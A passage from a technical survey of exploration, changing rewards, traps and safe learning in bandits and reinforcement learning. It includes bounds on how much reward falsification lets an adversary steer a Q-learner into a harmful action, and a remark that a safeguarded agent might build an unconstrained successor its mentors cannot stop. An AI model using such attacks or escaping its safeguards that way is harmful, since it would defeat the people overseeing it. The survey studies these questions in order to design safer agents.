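The theorem requires that the agent try the arm neither too rarely nor too often. Let N be the expected number of tries if nothing changes, and let α be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arm's old and new reward distributions, which measures how much a single try reveals about the change. N must then lie between 64/(9α) and T/(4α). For an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.4 before the change and 0.9 after it, α is 0.75, so N must lie between about 10 and a third of T. The √T limit holds outside this range too. (The preprint's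 numerical factor in c, 32/27, is at least twice what its proof supports, but this does not affect the dependence on T.)

The proof divides the run into stretches of equal length τ and improves the arm in one of them, chosen at random. The agent tries the arm Nτ/T times in an average stretch. For the arm just described, the proof sets τ to about 2.4T/N, so the agent averages two or three tries per stretch, too few to detect the change reliably. It therefore tends to play as if nothing had changed and loses reward for a number of rounds proportional to T/N. Each try of the arm loses a fixed amount of reward when nothing changes, so an agent with a small R must have a small N.

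### Two arms without noise

The conflict does not depend on noisy rewards. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments*, prove a √T limit with two arms whose losses are fixed numbers. Arm 1 always loses 1/2. Arm 2 loses 1 at first and may later switch to losing 0. A single try of arm 2 after the switch reveals it. For a million rounds and at most one switch, the argument runs as follows:

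1. Suppose that arm 2 never switches, and let N₂ be the expected number of times the agent tries it. Each try costs 1/2 more than arm 1.
2. If N₂ is at least 500, leave arm 2 unchanged. The agent's expected regret is at least 250.
3. If N₂ is below 500, divide the run into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In at least one block, the expected number of tries is below 1/2, so the agent has a chance of more than one half of not trying arm 2 in that block at all.
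4. Switch arm 2 at the start of that block. Until the agent tries arm 2, it sees exactly what it would have seen without the switch. With a chance of more than one half, it therefore plays arm 1 for all 1,000 rounds and loses 500, so its expected regret is again more than 250.

For T rounds, the same steps give a regret of at least √T/4. If the arms can change repeatedly, applying the argument to each part of the run in turn gives a lower bound of order √(ΓT), where Γ is the number of periods without a change. Whoever chooses when the arms change has to know the agent's policy but does not have to observe the agent's actions.

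The next table shows the choice that the agent faces if it spaces its tries of arm 2 evenly over a million rounds.

| Tries of arm 2 | Cost if nothing changes | Rounds between tries | Cost of a switch just after a try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (about log T) | 7 | 71,000 | 36,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |

The two losses always multiply to about 250,000, or T/4, as one would expect from Garivier and Moulines' inequality. With 1,000 tries, the agent loses at most about 1,000 in total, four times the lower bound.

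This theorem limits how fast exploration may fade but does not require permanent exploration. With two arms and ε = 1/√n, the agent makes about 1,000 non-greedy choices in a million rounds and takes about 2,000 rounds on average to detect a switch near the end. It is greedy in the limit, yet its regret has the best possible order for a single switch, provided it acts on what one try reveals. With ε = 1/n, it would probably take longer to detect a late switch than it had already run. With ψ fixed at 0.01, it detects a switch within about 100 rounds but loses 5,000 in reward over the million rounds even if nothing changes.

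If the arms keep changing at a constant rate, the learner cannot let its exploration rate fall toward zero. Garivier and Moulines' methods must then keep a memory of bounded length, and their regret bounds grow linearly with the number of rounds T.

### Choosing how much to forget

UCB has a second weakness, which Garivier and Moulines show in a simulation of 10,000 rounds. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 throughout. Another arm's probability starts at 0.4, rises to 0.9 at round 3,000 and falls back at round 5,000. UCB detected the rise quickly because its estimate for that arm was still uncertain. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first arm, even though it was observing the worse arm's rewards, because some 2,000 rounds of good rewards kept that arm's average high. UCB gives the nth observation of an arm a weight of 1/n, the same fading learning rate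 that keeps the three-state agent in z.

Both weaknesses have the same remedy, which is to forget old observations. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ rounds. If the agent has hardly tried an arm within the window, its bonus for that arm grows until it tries the arm again, so forgetting also makes the agent explore. For T rounds with Υ changes, the expected number of times that it plays a given arm when another is better is at most about

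(constant) · T (log τ)/τ + τΥ.

The first term counts the repeated tries, and the second counts one window of outdated data after each change. A longer window reduces the first term but increases the second. Their sum is smallest when the window length τ is near √(T log T/Υ), which gives regret of order √(ΥT log T). For rewards between 0 and 1, a million rounds and one change, Garivier and Moulines' formula gives a window of about 7,400 rounds.

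Discounted UCB keeps all observations but multiplies their weight by a factor γ in every round. For the same problem, the recommended γ is 0.99975, so observations lose most of their weight after about 4,000 rounds. Its regret bound is larger than that of sliding-window UCB by a factor of √(log T). For both methods, the designer must know roughly how many changes to expect. If the rewards never change, the best window is the whole run, and sliding-window UCB becomes ordinary UCB.

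### Detecting changes instead

An agent can also keep all its observations until it has evidence of a change, then discard them and start again. It still has to try apparently inferior arms to get this evidence, but it can adapt to the number of changes. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, credit AdSwitch, an algorithm from 2018, as the first to achieve near-optimal regret without knowing this number in advance. Their own version, ArmSwitch, has regret of order √(KT(S + 1)), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of times the best arm changes, so other changes do not raise the bound.

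ArmSwitch rechecks rejected arms at random times and for varying lengths. To detect a change of size ε, it needs about 1/ε² tries, and in its first episode it schedules such a check with probability ε/√(KT) in each round. With two arms (K = 2) and a million rounds (T = 10⁶), it schedules about 350 checks of four tries and 44 checks of 256 tries. A check ends early once the arm is clearly worse. Longer checks can detect smaller changes, and they can be rarer because missing a small change loses less reward per round.

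Manegueu, Carpentier and Yu (2021), in *Generalized non-stationary bandits*, likewise ignore changes that are too small to make a rejected arm the best. Their algorithm can therefore handle mean rewards that drift all the time, as long as the gaps between arms stay roughly constant except at a limited number of larger changes.

*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) splits regret into the parts due to delay in detecting changes, forced exploration, and ordinary learning between restarts. The procedure withholds the forced observations from the learner, so the learner's usual guarantee still applies. In *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026), exploration fades over time but returns to its initial level after each detected change. The regret is of order √(KMT log T), where M reflects the number of changes. Such an agent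 can become almost greedy during a long period without changes and still keep the √T rate.

These guarantees depend on changes being easy enough to detect. *Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2025) notes the ubiquitous assumption in this literature that the arms stay constant long enough for forced exploration to collect enough data. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*. Their framework, DAL, combines any learner designed for fixed rewards with a change detector and a schedule of forced exploration. If changes are large enough and far enough apart, DAL matches or improves on the best known regret bounds in every type of bandit they consider, without being given the number, size or timing of the changes.

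DAL's theorem applies only if the arms stay constant for a very long time. In DAL's experiments on linear bandits, which ran for 50,000 rounds with ten actions to monitor, the recommended schedule has a first cycle of about 166,000 rounds. DAL would therefore try each monitored action once and not force another try before its first restart. The theorem requires many such cycles around every change, so it does not apply to runs this short. DAL still beat all the competing methods in these experiments, with up to about 660 changes per run, probably because the experimental version also monitors the rewards that the learner collects by itself.

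### Changes that the agent can see without exploring

The √T limit applies because the agent does not see the rewards of arms it does not choose. If it saw the losses of both arms in Wei and colleagues' example, it would notice the switch at once, and they prove that its regret could stay below a constant however long the run. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies a learner that predicts a mean that changes S times and observes a noisy sample of it in every round. The learner's total squared error grows only logarithmically with T. It is at most of order (S + 1) log T, which is close to the lower bound they prove.

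Their guarantee requires no minimum size or spacing of changes, so the learner will miss some. A missed change leaves old data in the average that the learner uses as its reference, which makes the next change harder to detect. Gafni and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when the learner overlooks small or brief changes, as long as it reacts quickly to large ones.

An agent that sees only the reward of its chosen arm may still not need to explore. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study "global changes", in which all arms change together, as sensor readings in a factory can when a machine starts to fail. The agent can therefore detect a change from the arm it is already playing. Their method has no forced exploration, and its regret is logarithmic if nothing changes and of order √T, up to logarithmic factors,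 under global changes. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) considers a controller that learns to keep a system's output steady, and achieves logarithmic regret even when the system changes. An ideal controller leaves only unpredictable noise in the output, so any additional fluctuation is evidence of a change.

The infected three-state process is one of these easier cases. When z starts to look like y, the reward of the agent's preferred action changes at once, so the agent can notice without exploring. The same is true of every disguise in this process that changes the agent's behaviour. The bandit theorem proves a conflict in which the preferred action yields as much reward as before but another action has become better, so it does not prove the conflict that Åslund and colleagues describe.

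An infection could cause this harder problem if the bad state gave exactly the reward the agent expected and only an untried action revealed that something better was available. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) makes a similar point about hidden changes in a system's dynamics. Passive detection can fail because the observations contain no information about the change. A better statistical test would not help in that case, so the agent has to intervene to detect the change.

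### Changing rewards in full reinforcement learning

In an MDP, an agent may also have to reach a distant state before it can check whether anything has changed there. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, proved the first lower bounds for MDPs whose rewards and transitions change abruptly. In their setting, the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states, A actions and N changes. For any algorithm, there is such a process in which its regret is at least of order

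√(SAH³NT).

Their algorithm, DARLING, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. Among earlier algorithms that did not know N, the best valid bound grew like T^(3/4). A 2021 method, MASTER, appeared to do better, but Gerogiannis and colleagues found an error in its proof that they believe cannot be repaired. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of some random variables, but then uses their original probabilities. Gerogiannis and colleagues also calculate that MASTER would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes in tabular MDPs before its detector could react.

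DARLING runs an ordinary learner most of the time. At regular intervals, it inserts a probing episode in which it chooses every action uniformly at random. It uses the data from these episodes only to test whether any reward or transition probability has changed. If a test detects a change, DARLING discards everything and restarts the learner. Its guarantee assumes that changes are far enough apart and that random actions reach every state at every step of an episode with at least some fixed probability. In ten simulated environments, DARLING earned more reward than all its competitors, although almost every experiment violated these assumptions.

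The probing episodes share the disadvantage of random exploration near a cliff. In the three-state process, an agent that acts uniformly at random earns an average of 0.03 per step instead of 8.05, and in an environment with an inescapable trap it might get stuck forever. The theorem avoids part of this problem because every episode ends and the agent starts again, so an agent in z would lose at most the rest of that episode.

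The theorem also assumes that the agent always sees its true state, which is not the case in the infected MDP. DARLING's tests could still detect the attack, since taking action a in y would suddenly appear to lead back to y. The restarted learner would then do as well as one that faced the infection from the start.

### How little falsification can mislead a learner

The results on changing rewards all assume that the agent receives its true reward. Research on corrupted bandits drops this assumption. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of click fraud, in which automated searches that never lead to a click make a competitor's advertisement look unpopular. The arms stay the same, but an adversary may alter some of the rewards. The amount of corruption in a round is the largest alteration to any arm's reward, whether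 or not the agent chooses that arm, and C is the total over all rounds.

Corruption of order log T can cause linear regret. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a learner that tries all arms in turn and permanently rejects an arm once its average reward is clearly lower than another's. It bases this decision on order log T tries, so false rewards early in the run can make it reject the best arm. Like the agent in z, it cannot recover because it has stopped exploring. This learner knows which arm it is playing but has learned the wrong values, whereas the agent in z has learned the correct values but applies them in the wrong state.

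*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) proves that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order C, the total corruption, even if the algorithm knows C. Lykouris and colleagues come close to this limit without knowing C. Their algorithm runs several copies of a learner, from fast ones that tolerate little corruption to slow ones that tolerate a lot. In each round it picks one copy at random, and it picks the slow copies rarely, so they receive only a small share of the corruption. When a slow copy rejects an arm, the faster ones must reject it too. With K arms, each arm that falls short of the best by Δ adds regret of at most order KC/Δ, multiplied by logarithmic factors. If there is no corruption, this protection increases the regret bound by a factor of log T, where T is the number of rounds.

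Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, shows that corruption adds much less regret, of order √C, for learners that see the losses of all options, and proves a nearly tight lower bound for bandits. This is consistent with the lower bound of order C because the two results count different rewards. The order-C bound counts the true rewards, which matter when the falsification affects only what the learner sees. The √C rate applies when the altered rewards count as real, since a learner that follows false rewards then also receives them.

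The protection also depends on what the adversary knows. In Lykouris and colleagues' model, the adversary knows the probability of each arm but not which one the agent will draw, so it must corrupt many rounds to affect a few tries. In *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023), the adversary can target the learner's informative queries, which makes protection much harder. If a learner does not know C and has regret R(T) without corruption, a total corruption of 2R(T) can make its regret linear. For a learner with a regret of 500 over a million uncorrupted rounds, that is a total corruption of 1,000.

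Low regret is a weakness when rewards are falsified for the same reason as when they change. A learner with low regret rarely makes choices that are informative but add regret, so an adversary has few observations to falsify. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) shows this for a seller who learns from whether customers buy. In its lower bound, only prices above 1/2 can distinguish two possible markets, but each such price loses 1/2 if the customers' valuation is low. The paper uses this to prove that not knowing C itself adds regret when the regret guarantee must hold with high probability.

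Random faults do far less damage than targeted ones. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and Basu, 2023) allows each observation to be arbitrarily wrong with a fixed probability below one half, so the total corruption can grow in proportion to T, or even without limit. Its algorithm still achieves the lowest possible regret in the long run when the rewards are Gaussian with known variance. The sensor that shows y instead of z on a random 1% of steps does similarly little damage, because most observations remain correct and the errors are not concentrated on the important ones.

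### False rewards in the three-state process

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, derive limits for Q-learning when an attacker can change every reward by up to some amount D. Under the classical conditions on the learning rate, the estimates eventually stay within D/(1 − γ) of Q⋆. The agent therefore still learns the optimal policy if D is less than

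(1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap between the best and second-best Q-values in any state.

In the three-state process with γ = 0.9, the smallest gap is 0.9, so falsification of less than 0.045 per step does no lasting harm. An attacker must be able to change rewards by at least 1.9 per step to make the agent prefer a in z, where the gap is 38.5, and being able to change them by 36.6 is always enough. Permanent ε-greedy exploration does not remove this danger, because the attacker can also falsify the rewards of exploratory actions. In an infected MDP, a false observation makes the agent take a in z immediately, without any change to its rewards or estimates.

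False rewards would also disable the defences that work against false observations. An agent that sees y when it is in state z can learn from its losses or recognise the state from its last action and reward, but only if the reward of −30 is genuine. If an adversary changed it to 0.1, the agent would have no sign that it was in z.

An agent that expects both kinds of attack has to decide how to interpret a sudden loss. If it switches to b after a single −30, it leaves z immediately, but an adversary can also drive it away from a in the real y with one false reward. If it waits until the total discrepancy exceeds 3,000, it resists that manipulation but stays in z for 100 steps. Switching quickly is better in this process, because the agent loses only 0.5 per step by taking b unnecessarily in y, but about 38 per step by staying in z.

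## States that no exploration can leave

So far every bad state has had an exit, because the convergence theorems assume a communicating process. Suppose instead that taking a in z breaks the agent and moves it to a fourth state, d, where every action loses 30 and leads back to d. The rest of the three-state process stays the same, and all observations are correct. The best policy is still to alternate between y and z, which earns 8.05 per step.

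An agent with ε fixed at 0.02, so that ψ is 0.01, takes action a on an average of one in a hundred visits to z and ends up in d after about 200 steps on average. Reducing ε as 1/n only delays this. If the agent already prefers b in z and has avoided d for a thousand visits, it has a 50% chance of being in d by the four-thousandth visit, and it eventually gets there with probability one. The infinite exploration that guarantees an agent will leave any trap it can escape therefore also guarantees that this agent will enter one it can't. Under a schedule such as ε = 1/n², the agent might never take a, but it explores too little for the convergence theorem to apply.

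### Optimal from wherever the agent ends up

For environments with irreversible mistakes, Lattimore and Hutter introduced the standard of asymptotic optimality in 2011. The next observation and reward may depend on the whole history h of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so do values, after rescaling. Let V⋆(h) be the highest value that any policy can achieve after h, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy. The gap V⋆(h) − V(h) must vanish in every environment of some large class, usually all those with computable probabilities. There are three main versions:

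- Strong asymptotic optimality: the gap goes to zero with probability one.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average gap over all steps so far goes to zero with probability one.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap goes to zero.

An agent that acts badly on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and perfectly otherwise, is only weakly optimal. Another agent divides its time into ten-step periods and commits to a bad plan in the kth period with probability 1/k. This agent is optimal in mean because bad periods become ever less likely, but it is not strongly optimal because the probabilities sum to infinity, so bad periods never stop.

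All three versions compare the agent with the best policy after h, and h includes any mistakes the agent has already made. In state d, every policy loses 30 per step, so the gap is zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, remark that an agent in a trap is finally acting optimally. Regret is a stricter standard when its benchmark is the best policy from the start, because the agent's regret then grows as long as it stays in d.

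Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment over a planning period, and then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove that it is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments. To prove that its regret is sublinear, they also have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

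An asymptotically optimal agent has to test possible traps, even though it can fall into one and still count as asymptotically optimal. Suppose Thompson sampling has never taken a in z and assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that a leads to maximal reward forever. If no other observation bears on this hypothesis, its probability stays at 1% until the agent takes a in z. In each planning period, the agent has a 1% chance of drawing the hypothesis, and when it does, it goes to z to take a. After 69 periods, it has an even chance of having done so. An agent that always refused to take a in z would be safe in the process with state d, but it would never become optimal in the environment where the hypothesis is true.

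### Why such an agent tries everything

Cohen and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Their No Heaven Assumption is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1, so the agent never permanently secures near-maximal reward. To formalise opportunity, they call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed, computable plan of k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε.

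According to the theorem, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer harm itself.

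The proof is by contradiction:

1. Take any computable plan and any situation that recurs forever. Suppose the agent carries out the plan from that situation only five times.
2. Construct a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has carried out the plan a sixth time, and then pays the maximal reward forever. This environment is also computable.
3. Since the agent never makes a sixth attempt, it sees the same things in both environments and acts in the same way.
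4. In the second environment, completing the plan once more would be worth 1, but the agent's own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven Assumption. The gap therefore never vanishes, and the agent is not asymptotically optimal in the second environment.
5. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often, including any plan that destroys it with probability ε. It survives N attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero.

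For plans of several steps, the proof extends the plan one step at a time. If ε is 1%, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove the same result for weakly optimal agents when the opportunity for the event recurs on a positive fraction of all steps.

Thompson sampling and two other agents known to be asymptotically optimal try everything even without the No Heaven Assumption, so that assumption is not what makes the result so bleak. The definition of optimality is more demanding because it covers every computable environment, however contrived, including one where an action that has failed five times leads to paradise on the sixth attempt.

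A designer could rule out such environments, for instance by assuming a finite MDP, where the effect of an action depends only on the current state. The agent would then need only a limited number of tries to learn what each action does. But in z, one try is fatal, so to protect the agent, the designer must either know something about which actions are dangerous or accept that the agent may never find the best policy.

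### Agents that stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises its expected reward under its beliefs, so it explores only while it expects exploring to increase that reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments, is Bayes-optimal but not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always earns 0.5. The other either never earns anything, or earns nothing before some unknown step i and 1 at every step from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "never" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, counting from 0. Trying the uncertain action at step 0, and staying with it if it earns 1, is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, the probability that it will ever earn anything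 falls to 1/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. Another try can be worthwhile only if this probability exceeds 1/11, so any failure from step 9 on ends exploration permanently.

If the uncertain action starts to yield reward at step 1,000, the agent never finds out and gets half of what it could. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that don't. But a Bayesian agent is not guaranteed to stop in time, because that depends on its prior. If its prior were optimistic about a in z, it would enter d at the first opportunity. Leike and colleagues cite an earlier result that a sufficiently bad prior can keep a Bayesian agent on an arbitrarily bad policy, as long as that policy yields some reward.

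### An adversary that remembers the first move

An adversary can create an inescapable trap even in a bandit problem, which has no states. The adversary in the √T lower bound for changing rewards fixes the losses in advance, but *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) allows the losses in each round to depend on all of the agent's previous actions.

The usual definition of regret is not meaningful against an adversary that reacts to the agent's actions. It compares the agent's loss with the loss from playing some fixed action instead, but assumes the adversary would have reacted as it did to the agent's actual play. An agent could therefore achieve low regret by provoking the adversary into making every action equally bad. Arora and colleagues instead use policy regret, which is the agent's expected loss minus the loss it would have had by playing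 the best fixed action from the first round, with the adversary reacting to that action.

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret. With two actions, the proof takes four steps:

1. The algorithm picks its first action with certain probabilities. Let y be the more likely action, with probability p ≥ 1/2. The adversary knows the algorithm and therefore knows y.
2. The first round costs nothing. In every later round, both actions lose 1 if the agent's first action was y, and 0 if it was not.
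3. The agent's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), which is at least (T − 1)/2.
4. Playing the other action throughout would have cost nothing, so the policy regret is also at least (T − 1)/2.

Over a million rounds, the agent loses about 500,000 on average. Its ordinary regret is zero, because both actions lose the same amount in each round. Asymptotic optimality is lenient in the same way, because it compares the agent with a benchmark that is caught in the same trap. After the first round, memory and exploration are useless, since the agent can no longer influence anything.

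Adversaries that react continually can do similar damage to particular algorithms. EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, assigns each arm a probability of being chosen. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that computes the same probabilities and sets each arm's loss equal to its current probability. EXP3 then moves towards choosing the arms uniformly and, with two arms, loses about 1/2 per round. If it had stayed with one arm, its average loss would have gone to zero.

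Learning becomes possible again if the adversary's memory is bounded, so that the losses in each round depend only on the current action and the last m. The agent can then repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds and give an ordinary bandit algorithm the average loss of the batch as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of each batch still reflect earlier choices. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

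τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term, but they leave the algorithm with fewer observations. For EXP3, whose ordinary regret grows like √J, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). With two arms, a million rounds and m = 1, the recommended batch is 47 rounds long and the policy regret bound is about 43,000. The agent doesn't need to know m. Arora and colleagues had no matching lower bound in 2012, so they could not say whether a better rate was possible.

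Bounded memory serves the same purpose here as the communicating assumption does in an MDP. A mistake stops mattering after m rounds, so the agent can risk making one.

### Traps that a learner cannot locate safely

The argument about the first move holds even without a hostile adversary. Suppose one of two actions, a and b, earns 1 each time, and the other leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. An agent that does not know which is which takes a first with probability p. It loses almost all possible reward with probability p if a leads to the trap, and with probability 1 − p if b does. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, however long the agent runs. No algorithm's average regret can therefore go to zero under both hypotheses, and in this sense the pair is unlearnable.

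With a prior, the expected loss depends on how sure the agent is about which action is safe. If it is 99% sure that a is the safe action, it should take a, and it loses 1% of the possible reward on average. More time or patience does not reduce this loss. A prior that contains traps can still be learnable. If b is fatal under every hypothesis, the agent avoids b. The problem arises when the trap's location differs between hypotheses and the agent has no safe way to find out where it is.

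In some problems the agent can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies bandits in which a single action can cause irreparable harm and, unlike in most other work, the agent has no one to ask for help. It proves two impossibility results about the need for caution and its limits, and gives a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret whenever the inputs come from a fixed distribution.

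### Letting someone else explore

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can delegate individual actions to an adviser. The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a subroutine that decides which actions to delegate. The adviser must never take an unsafe action and must sometimes take the optimal one, but may otherwise be mediocre. Under these conditions, the agent's average regret against the optimal policy goes to zero as the discount factor approaches one. In the process with two actions, an adviser who takes action a shows that it is safe, so the agent never has to test action b. The guarantee requires finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor.

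Cohen and colleagues drop the restriction to finite environments. Their agent, Mentee, defers to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by doing so. Because its prior contains only finite uncertainty, this probability goes to zero. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps and earned more than the mentor did. It also beat Thompson sampling and the two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee is safe only when it explores, but when it acts on its own, it may still enter a trap that it mistakes for a good place.

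Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this remaining danger with a pessimistic agent. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose the agent has two models, with probabilities of 97% and 3%. A familiar action is worth 0.6 under both models, while a new action is worth 0.9 under the first and 0 under the second. The new action has the higher expected value, 0.873. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first model and takes the new action. With β = 0.99, it considers both models and takes the familiar action.

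A pessimistic agent would never learn anything new by itself, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. At each step, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value in that world exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For any event in a chosen complexity class, the designer can set β so that, with probability arbitrarily close to one, the agent is never the first to cause the event. The designer does not have to specify the event in advance. However, the agent is intractable to compute, and the theorem gives no rate at which it catches up with its mentor.

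### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) achieve a similar effect with a simpler agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, and they do give rates. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is large. The agent maximises ordinary expected value and hands control to a mentor whenever that value falls to −1 or below.

This prevents unprecedented events because the agent gives some probability to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally until some event E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. This hypothesis mirrors the environment in the proof that an optimal agent tries everything, but with a hell in place of the heaven. Nothing the agent sees before E can be evidence against it. If the hypothesis has a probability of 1/1,000 when E first happens, the agent's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)/1,000, which is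 −1 when L is 1,999. The hypothesis is more probable when E has a shorter description. So if L is large enough, the agent's own policy never triggers a simple event before a mentor has done so.

The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times to learn from them. At step t, it has probability t^(−1/3) of starting a mentor-led stretch of ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. The share of steps under a mentor falls slowly to zero. With γ = 0.9, a mentor controls about 19% of the steps after a million steps, and about 0.5% after 10¹².

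The expected number of handovers for safety has a fixed upper bound of (L/(1 − γ)) ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment. This bound can be very large. If L is 2,000, γ is 0.9 and describing the environment takes 100 bits, the bound is about 1.4 million steps. Each additional bit in the description of the events to be avoided doubles both the required L and the bound.

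Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several weaknesses. The agent is not computable. It treats harmless novelty like dangerous novelty, so it cannot achieve anything that requires a simple event its mentors never cause. The mentors must also remain safe when they take over partway through a course of action they would not have chosen. And the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

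### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

These agents rely on Bayesian beliefs over large sets of possible worlds, which are hard or impossible to compute. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses a measure of similarity between situations. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all payoffs is its overall chance of survival. The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the difference in safety is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

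Even then, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of rounds may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the inputs are random points between 0 and 1, an interval divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe that peaks at 0.00005 in the middle of the section. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern. An agent that can ask for help 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 0.000025 each, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

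The agent can do far better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. It trains a standard learner to predict the mentor's action. If the mentor chose that action when the agent asked for help in a similar situation, the agent follows the prediction. Otherwise, it asks for help again. Mistakes then happen only where they do little harm, and the total added risk of catastrophe goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

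Plaut and colleagues left open whether this approach could also secure high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can, without changing the algorithm. Regret here compares the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state and follows its own path. An agent that falls into a trap while the mentor reaches a good state therefore has linear regret, whereas asymptotic optimality would not penalize the fall. An algorithm that adds a risk of at most ρ in the catastrophe problem has regret of at most (T + 1)ρ in the MDP, so its regret is sublinear if the risk vanishes.

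Both the regret and the number of queries grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 queries if n is 1, but about 530,000 if n is 10. The agent has to cover the whole space of states with queries, and that space grows exponentially with n.

The next table compares the guarantees over T steps.

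| Work | Environment | Helper | Performance | Steps decided by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Finite MDP, finitely many hypotheses | Always safe, sometimes optimal | Approaches the optimal policy | Occasional |
| Cohen and Hutter | Any in a countable class | Any policy in a countable class | At least the mentor's in the limit | Share goes to zero, no rate |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Any computable environment | One or more mentors | Close to the best mentor's or better, except on about T^(2/3) steps | About T^(2/3) log T |
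| Plaut and colleagues | MDP with infinitely many states | Policy from a known, learnable class | Regret of about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) against the mentor | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The agents also differ in how they cope with false observations. Plaut and colleagues' method requires the agent to see its state and to measure distances between states perfectly. If z looks exactly like a familiar state y, the agent does not ask for help when it most needs to. Kosoy's guarantee is also for MDPs and does not cover this case either.

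The two Bayesian designs allow observations to depend on the whole history, so an infected process is one of their possible environments. The first time the agent takes a in y and sees y again, a new event with a short description has occurred. If L is large enough, the agent of Ebtekar and Cohen would then hand over to a mentor, and a mentor who knows the way out would take b.
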